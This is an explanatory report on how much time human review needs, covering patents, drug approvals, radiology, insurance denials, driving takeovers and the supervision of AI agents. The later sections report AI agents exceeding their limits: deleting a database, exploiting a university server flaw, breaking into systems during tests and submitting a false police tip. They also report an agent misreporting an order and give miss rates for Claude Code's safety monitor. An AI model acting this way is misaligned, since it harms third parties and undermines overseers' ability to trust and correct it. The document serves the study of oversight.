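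Selection could also bias the results, because the examiners who reach the top grade are not a random sample. Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record removes fixed differences between people. But the researchers can separate the effect of promotion from that of experience only for examiners who stayed at each grade long enough, and those who rose quickly may have reacted differently.

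Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as one at GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. According to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, they later estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in the costs of obtaining patents and litigating them. Jotwell also reports that applications rejected by hurried examiners were no more likely to be appealed. Hurry therefore seems to have led examiners to grant more patents they should have rejected, without a visible increase in wrongful rejections.

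### Approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers can feel rushed even when they have months to decide. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return must meet deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and ten months, originally 12, for most others. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

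Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but said the FDA's own records had errors too, and stood by the conclusion (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

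According to the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 in Fierce Healthcare, severe safety problems emerged with 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the result noticeably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) studied the question again with more years of data. It first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four, and the rate then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the law, month six had fewer approvals than the months on either side.

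They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The comparisons adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

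Selection is a bigger problem here than in the patent study, because nobody assigned drugs at random to a decision date. If reviewers approve the clear cases early and argue about the doubtful ones until time runs out, the drugs approved just before the deadline will have more safety problems even if the hurry did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. But medicine changed over those decades, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

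If time pressure did cause the problems, it may have done so late in the process. Carpenter and colleagues examined records of the FDA's outside advisory committees and suggest that reviewers had too little time to settle warning labels and risk management plans. A drug can be worth approving and still harm people if its label omits a danger. An agency with a fixed deadline could reduce this risk by finishing its main assessment earlier and keeping the last few weeks for the label.

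The study includes only approved drugs, so it can't show whether deadlines also led the FDA to reject good ones. It doesn't show that the deadlines did more harm than good, either. Patients got new treatments sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this benefit could outweigh the added safety problems.

### Faster reading of scans and code

Radiologists' pace is easier to control. Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five experienced radiologists each to read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed, which averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan, and then 12 similar scans in half the time. Another experienced radiologist checked the reports for mistakes.

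*The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) reports that the five readers made six major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, a rise from 10% to about 27%. A "miss" here is an error in reading a scan, not approval of someone else's flawed work. Reading at double speed saved about half an hour for each additional major miss.

Five of the 16 misses at double speed were in the simplest group of scans, so a hospital can't assume that hurrying is safe when a case looks easy. But the study was a small pilot. Even if every scan counted as independent evidence, the true increase in misses could be from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The radiologists also knew that they were working unusually fast and had no time to get used to it.

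Hospital records show a much weaker link. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, compared how long radiologists spent on scans they judged normal with how many polyps they found overall. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with only a 1% increase in the detection rate. Reading time had no clear relationship with the share of reported polyps that turned out to be real.

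These results are compatible because the radiologists in the hospital records mostly set their own pace, while the pilot study made the same people read faster. Radiologists who choose to read quickly may be more skilled, which can make up for the shorter time. A manager who sees that fast radiologists do nearly as well as slow ones therefore can't conclude that the slow ones could safely speed up.

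Lines per hour is the usual measure of pace in reviewing computer code. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own designs and code under a method called the Personal Software Process. Developers who reviewed more slowly removed a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis adjusted for their ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, they found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

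At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds per line. An AI agent can write 2,000 lines in minutes, and a person would need ten hours to review them at that pace and could still miss many of the defects. A company that has its agents' code reviewed at 2,000 lines an hour may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

Kemerer and Paulk's figures may not carry over exactly to AI-written code, because their developers already knew what the code was supposed to do. People reviewing unfamiliar code need time to work that out, although they may also notice mistakes that the author has stopped seeing. The developers also chose their own pace, and those who reviewed slowly may have done other things well that an adjustment for ability doesn't fully capture. But the study examined reading speed directly, unlike the older comparisons of inspection with and without meetings.

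### Denials signed in batches

Some organisations allow so little time that a real review is impossible. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the US health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

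Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, and former employees said that the doctors didn't see patients' records. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

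The denials took effect only after a doctor signed them, so each one formally had human approval. But a person reading at 250 words a minute gets through only five words in 1.2 seconds. More time with the same screen might not have helped much, because the information needed to question a denial was in the patient's file.

Cigna used such a quick check because it made it profitable to deny claims that the company would otherwise have paid. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so for cheap tests it cost less to pay the claim. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. A proper review of each claim could have cost more than that.

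Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and said that PxDx speeds up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company added that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies a claim. It also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*, Cigna also said that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.

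Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for judging the review, because a doctor was supposed to check the software's proposed decision, and that arrangement is the same whether the software uses a simple list or a language model. The company's point about appeals is more relevant, since easy correction would limit the harm from a hasty denial, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

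The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth allege that 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. People sometimes apply the figure to Cigna's denials, but it isn't in ProPublica's report on Cigna.

Even an accurate reversal rate would not show how many denials were wrong. Suppose patients appeal 5% of denials and win 90% of those appeals. We then know that 4.5% of all denials were wrong and 0.5% survived a challenge, but we know nothing about the other 95%. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, though some patients with strong cases won't bother to appeal a small bill. To find the error rate, somebody would have to review a random sample of all denials.

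### What the law asks for

Laws often set a maximum time for a review, such as the UK's four business days for a suspicious payment, but they seldom set a minimum. They usually describe the quality of the review instead. California, for example, requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), one question in the Cigna litigation was whether an algorithm could provide the individual review that state law requires, or whether only a person could. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with that state's rules.

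In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for certain contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

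The article sets no minimum time that a person must spend on a case for the decision to stop being "solely" automated. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that the involvement must be more than a token gesture, that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they should consider all the relevant data. This last condition implies a minimum time. If the relevant data fill ten pages of 500 words, reading them alone takes about 20 minutes.

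Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, also sets no minimum review time. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't specify how carefully each of them should check.

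Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The EDPS is more direct about time in its 2025 briefing, although it says the briefing is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, rather than being a procedural formality. It also says that people can handle unexpected situations only if they have enough time to react and an interface that helps them intervene. It doesn't specify how many seconds or minutes are enough, which would be hard to do in a briefing that covers both self-driving cars and welfare claims.

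In the briefing, the EDPS also questions whether a human signature makes a decision human. It argues that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. When people rely this heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to oversee it accordingly.

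An organisation that follows this advice can't assume that the officer who accepts the recommendation is a safeguard. It has to change how that officer works or add another check, and then find out whether that made a difference.

### What a time record can prove

Review time is an obvious thing to check because software can record when a reviewer opens a case and when they decide. An auditor can then compare review times across thousands of cases without having to understand the cases themselves.

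A very fast decision can be strong evidence that no real review took place. An auditor can list the steps a proper review requires and work out the least time they could take. If a reviewer is supposed to read a 600-line code change at 200 lines an hour, an approval after ten minutes shows that they didn't. The reviewer may have an innocent explanation, such as having read the change earlier in another program, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion. In the Cigna case, however, former employees said the doctors had not seen the patient records elsewhere.

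A long review time proves much less than a short one, because the case may have stayed open on the screen during lunch, or the reviewer may have spent an hour on the wrong document. The Cigna doctor who handled the blood-test appeal upheld the denial on the grounds that the patient had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. The test was meant to find out whether he had one, and the review didn't catch this problem, however long it took.

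A normal reading time is also hard to define. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* warns that plaintiffs may blame a missed diagnosis on the radiologist reading too quickly, although there is no good scientific measure of how fast a radiologist should read. In the study of bowel scans, radiologists took an average of 17.4 minutes to read a normal scan at one centre and 34.6 minutes elsewhere, so a radiologist working at the first centre's typical pace would look careless by the standards used elsewhere.

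Reviewers can meet a minimum review time without reviewing more carefully. If Cigna had made its doctors spend at least two minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed at least 10,000 hours instead of 100, but they could have opened each claim and answered email until the time was up. The extra time may not help even those who keep looking at the case, just as the forced waits did not improve answers to reasoning puzzles.

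Records of what reviewers did are better evidence. Frakes and Wasserman knew how many hours the patent office allowed for each application, but not how many the examiner spent. They could still show that examiners searched less when allowed fewer hours, because the files listed the earlier inventions each examiner had found and the grounds for each rejection. A company that reviews AI outputs could also record which files a reviewer opened, which tests they ran and what they changed.

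Reviewers can fake some of these signs too, for instance by clicking through files without reading them or pasting in a standard reason. A reason that depends on a detail in the file is harder to fake. An insurer could require a doctor who signs a denial to name the entry in the patient's record that supports it, and an auditor could check a sample of those entries in a few minutes each.

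## Supervising automated systems and AI agents in real time

Someone supervising a moving car or a working AI agent has to keep up with a situation that changes as they watch, whereas a radiologist, even one reading at double speed, can look at the same image twice. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but need a person to take over when they reach their limits.

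### Taking back control of a car

Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the event that requires a takeover, to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

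Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, looked for patterns across studies, and combined the two approaches. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking away from the road, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert or no alert. Age had no consistent effect.

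Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are in the most danger. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that collisions are outliers among takeover times. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A warning long enough for the average driver would be much too short for some of these takeovers.

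A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within two seconds and swerving into a car they haven't noticed. The meta-analysis measured only speed, but Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that also considered quality. One review of 11 studies found that drivers with more warning took over later but did it better, and concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. In another review, drivers with three seconds' warning took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds' warning took 3.04. The four extra seconds therefore gave drivers about two more seconds to understand the situation before acting, and about two more to finish the manoeuvre.

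Liang, Calvert and van Lint argue that a warning can also come too early, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe the relationship between warning time and success as an inverted U that peaks when the warning is somewhat longer than the driver needs. The curve is a sketch rather than a fit to data, and its measure of success includes comfort and efficiency, so it doesn't show that long warnings cause crashes. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left drivers an average of six seconds beyond a takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

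That adds up to nearly nine seconds, about as long as the PocketOS agent took to delete the database. But a driver hears an alarm and knows what a stopped car looks like. An engineer watching the agent would have had no alarm and would have needed to work out which database an identifier referred to.

### Attention over long watches

Without an alarm, the supervisor has to keep paying attention while nothing happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and over 25% in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

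Reliable automation can make real-time supervision harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation to AI agents. Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what is going on when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. The work is a position paper, and the evidence it cites on how AI agents affect people's skills is still early.

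Lapses of attention during long periods of monitoring can be fatal. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian and gave no alert until a fraction of a second before the impact. The operator had been looking down, distracted by a phone, and looked back at the road about one second before the impact, which is less than half the average takeover time in the simulator studies.

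The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for having no adequate way to counter operators' complacency. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one some months earlier, and its managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did.

Watching a phone is different from losing concentration while trying to watch the road. But a job with almost nothing to do makes the phone more tempting, and a company can predict this even if it can't predict which operator will give in. An alert with 5.6 seconds of warning might have helped, though a distracted driver seems to need seven.

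### Watching an AI agent work

People who use AI agents are also tempted to turn to other things while the agent runs. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 10 of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But 11 also switched to other work while it ran, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

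Watching an agent closely doesn't guarantee that a person will see what it does. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that click and type on websites as a person would. They gave 14 people at a large technology company 30 minutes to design such an agent for a coffee chain's website. Participants ran their agents on the real site, using a real customer account with payment details, and thought aloud as they worked.

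The agent's actions appeared on the web page and its messages in a panel beside the page. Seven participants found it hard to follow both at once. Seven missed quick or subtle actions, such as adding an item to the shopping cart. One participant expected one item in the cart at checkout and found four. Seven had to pause the agent to keep up, and one stopped reading the messages and watched only the page.

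The researchers say participants missed actions because they had to follow two things at once. Their lists support this only partly, since just two of the seven participants who missed actions are also among the seven listed as struggling to follow both. Some participants had also hidden information about the agent's actions. One had turned off the on-screen previews and didn't notice the agent adding four croissants. Participants were also designing and talking, so someone who was only supervising might have missed less.

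Still, other researchers saw the same difficulty. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and the page it was working on, and they often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Reading only the agent's messages is also unsafe, because they can be wrong. In the coffee study, one agent reported ordering a large latte when it had ordered a medium.

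Experienced developers seem to have largely stopped watching coding agents live. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked, and reviewing the result.

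In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers rarely monitored their agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Those who did monitor mostly glanced at the logs or noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The researchers suspect that developers could skip live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks with results that were easy to check.

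That approach may not suit an agent that works for hours or takes actions nobody can undo. The evidence is also limited, since 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews show what people remember doing rather than what they did.

People can fail to notice that an agent's work needs a closer look, even when the work isn't changing as they review it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, at their own pace. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

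Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led participants to fix the defect in the other tasks.

In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. This seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

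### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command. This is held review because the action waits for an answer, but a user who gets dozens of prompts an hour can hardly study each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people no longer paying close attention to what they approve as "approval fatigue". It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

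A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. A good but slightly overcautious reviewer might reject 9 of the dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones, for an approval rate of 97%. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would probably stop none of the dangerous ones.

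Planting a dangerous request can show which kind of reviewer someone is. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

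This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because fresh testers also missed about five in six dangerous commands. Faster, less careful testers may also have been more likely to get past 50 prompts, which could explain part of the fall to 5%. The testers also had little to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own data.

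Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Experience changes how people supervise, too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

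Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for some of the rise. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by saying no to one, so they have to interrupt instead. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if experienced users watched no more closely.

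In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these categories, and the figures don't show how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed.

### How many agents one person can supervise

People increasingly run several agents at once. Suppose an agent works alone for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I. Each agent takes up I out of every N + I minutes, so one person can supervise about

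(N + I) / I

agents. Researchers who study people controlling teams of robots, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call this number the fan-out.

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, each cycle takes 25 minutes, so one supervisor can handle at most 25/5, or five, agents. The supervisor attends to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 5, the second from 5 to 10, and so on. They finish with the fifth at minute 25, just as the first needs attention again.

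This schedule works only if every agent stops on schedule. If working and attention times vary randomly around the same averages, as in the textbook queueing model, each agent waits an average of about six minutes for attention each time it stops. The supervisor is still idle about a fifth of the time, because all the agents are sometimes working at once.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between agents. If the supervisor needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, I rises to seven minutes and the limit falls to just under four. Longer runs may not raise the limit, because they can leave more to check. If each agent works for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review, the limit is still five.

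A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't measure the quality of the review. Someone who clicks "approve" after ten seconds could supervise 121 agents that each work for 20 minutes. The formula also counts only the attention that agents wait for. With five agents on the original schedule, each one runs unwatched 80% of the time. The limit is therefore useful for planning reviews that agents wait for, but not for working out how many agents a person could stop in the middle of a mistake.

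### Comparing the remedies

Pausing by default is the most direct way to let people catch up, because it turns live review into held review. In the coffee study, half the participants paused the agent themselves. This shows that they needed more time, but not that pausing prevents missed actions, since at least four of the seven participants who missed actions also paused the agent at some point. Pausing before every action would also bring back the endless prompts.

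Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently think more about plans, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it easier to change a design before the agent had written the code. However, people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. An agent can also depart from a good plan. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job, and a plan for that job would probably not have mentioned deleting the database.

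Prompting only for risky steps would leave people far fewer decisions to make. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the 17% figure for fresh testers suggests this isn't enough by itself. People may also need a reason to expect that the prompt in front of them is dangerous.

An AI monitor could give them that reason. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with an AI check that has two stages. A fast, cautious filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If those error rates held for 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, a person would see:

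| What the person has to review | Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Actions flagged by the first filter | about 94 | about 9 | 10% |
| Actions flagged by both filters | about 12 | about 8 | 67% |

A person who gets 12 prompts, most of them about real dangers, has the time and a reason to look closely. But about two dangerous actions get past the filters unreviewed, compared with about one with the first filter alone. If a company has time to review 94 actions properly, it may do better to use only the first filter.

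The full check missed 17% of the 52 real cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, reports a much higher miss rate, partly because the check didn't cover some file edits.

Auto mode doesn't usually alert a person when it blocks an action, though. The agent normally looks for a safer way to continue, and it goes back to prompting the person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

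The best evidence for this decision is the experiment with planted commands, in which auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to just 89.6% and would have meant a prompt for every action.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions provides weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by an AI model.

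In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm, which limits the damage even when the person and the monitor both miss something.

The testers' 13.6% is also a poor benchmark for human review, because they were clicking quickly through a stream of prompts with little at stake. It doesn't measure how well an engineer would do with one suspicious command, the relevant files and half an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

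## Review after the fact: logs, sampling and repair

Nobody can study every action of a busy agent before it happens, so companies do much of their checking afterwards. They have to record what the agent did, choose which records to read, read them and act on what they find. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on one record, but that doesn't help if the flawed action is in a record nobody chose, or if nobody acts on the finding.

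The record has to include the agent's individual steps, because its final answer may look fine. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one case, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises, Claude could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Someone reading only the finished analysis might have had no reason to suspect this.

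### How much a sample can catch

Suppose reviewers read a random fraction s of all cases, and spot the flaw in a flawed case with probability d if they read it. They then have a chance of s·d of catching any particular flawed case. If k cases are flawed, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s·d)^k

With d at 80%, this gives:

| Flawed cases | Reading 5% | Reading 20% | Reading everything |
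|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 5 | 18% | 58% | over 99% |
| 20 | 56% | 97% | over 99% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

Reviewing a 5% sample is a reasonable way to find a mistake that an agent keeps making, but it will probably miss a single disaster. Even repeated mistakes can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. If flawed cases keep arriving, an average of 25 will have occurred by the time reviewers catch one. Those cases would cost $2,500 in total at $100 each, or $1.25 million at $50,000 each, plus any further losses before reviewers read the records.

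Reviewers with limited hours also have to choose between reading carefully and reading widely. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for 10,000 logs. At 12 minutes each, it can read 500, the 5% sample above. At three minutes each, it can read 2,000. Even if hurrying cuts d from 80% to 30%, the chance of catching at least one of twenty flawed cases rises from 56% to 71%. Hurrying helps here because the flaw recurs, so the team has several chances to notice it. It wouldn't help with a flaw that takes ten minutes of cross-checking to see, because d would be close to zero at three minutes per log.

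The formula assumes that each flawed case gives reviewers an independent chance to catch the flaw, but flaws with a common cause often look alike. Suppose reviewers always recognise 80% of the kinds of flaw that occur and never recognise the other 20%. If 200 cases share one flaw, the chance of catching it is then about 80% instead of nearly 100%. Reading more cases won't raise that chance, but adding a second reviewer with different knowledge might.

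Choosing cases well can help far more than reading faster. Suppose software flags 2% of cases, including 60% of the flawed ones. If reviewers read every flagged case and use the rest of their 5% for a random sample of the others, their chance of catching any given flawed case rises from 4% to 49%. The random sample adds little to that figure, but reviewers need it to learn what the software misses.

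### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had to choose which cases to read from a much larger set when it looked for times that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have got online, and found three incidents.

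In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. In the formula, s had been zero for that incident, so even a perfect reader would not have found it. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months, the usual minimum retention period for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, might no longer have had its January logs by August.

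Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is encouraging but a weak test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, and Claude might overlook the same things when reviewing that it got wrong as an agent.

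### A false tip and a two-month delay

In the best-known case in Anthropic's October report, which involved no hacking, the company had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer.

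Anthropic had told its model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was closer to three months, since Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as it had finished its technical review.

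The order of the search probably explains much of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company started in July with cybersecurity tests in which Claude should have had no internet access. Anthropic later added tests that gave Claude access on purpose, but it looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins and turned to milder ones only after finding none. This order was sensible for finding the most dangerous behaviour, but it left a false statement in a police system for over two months.

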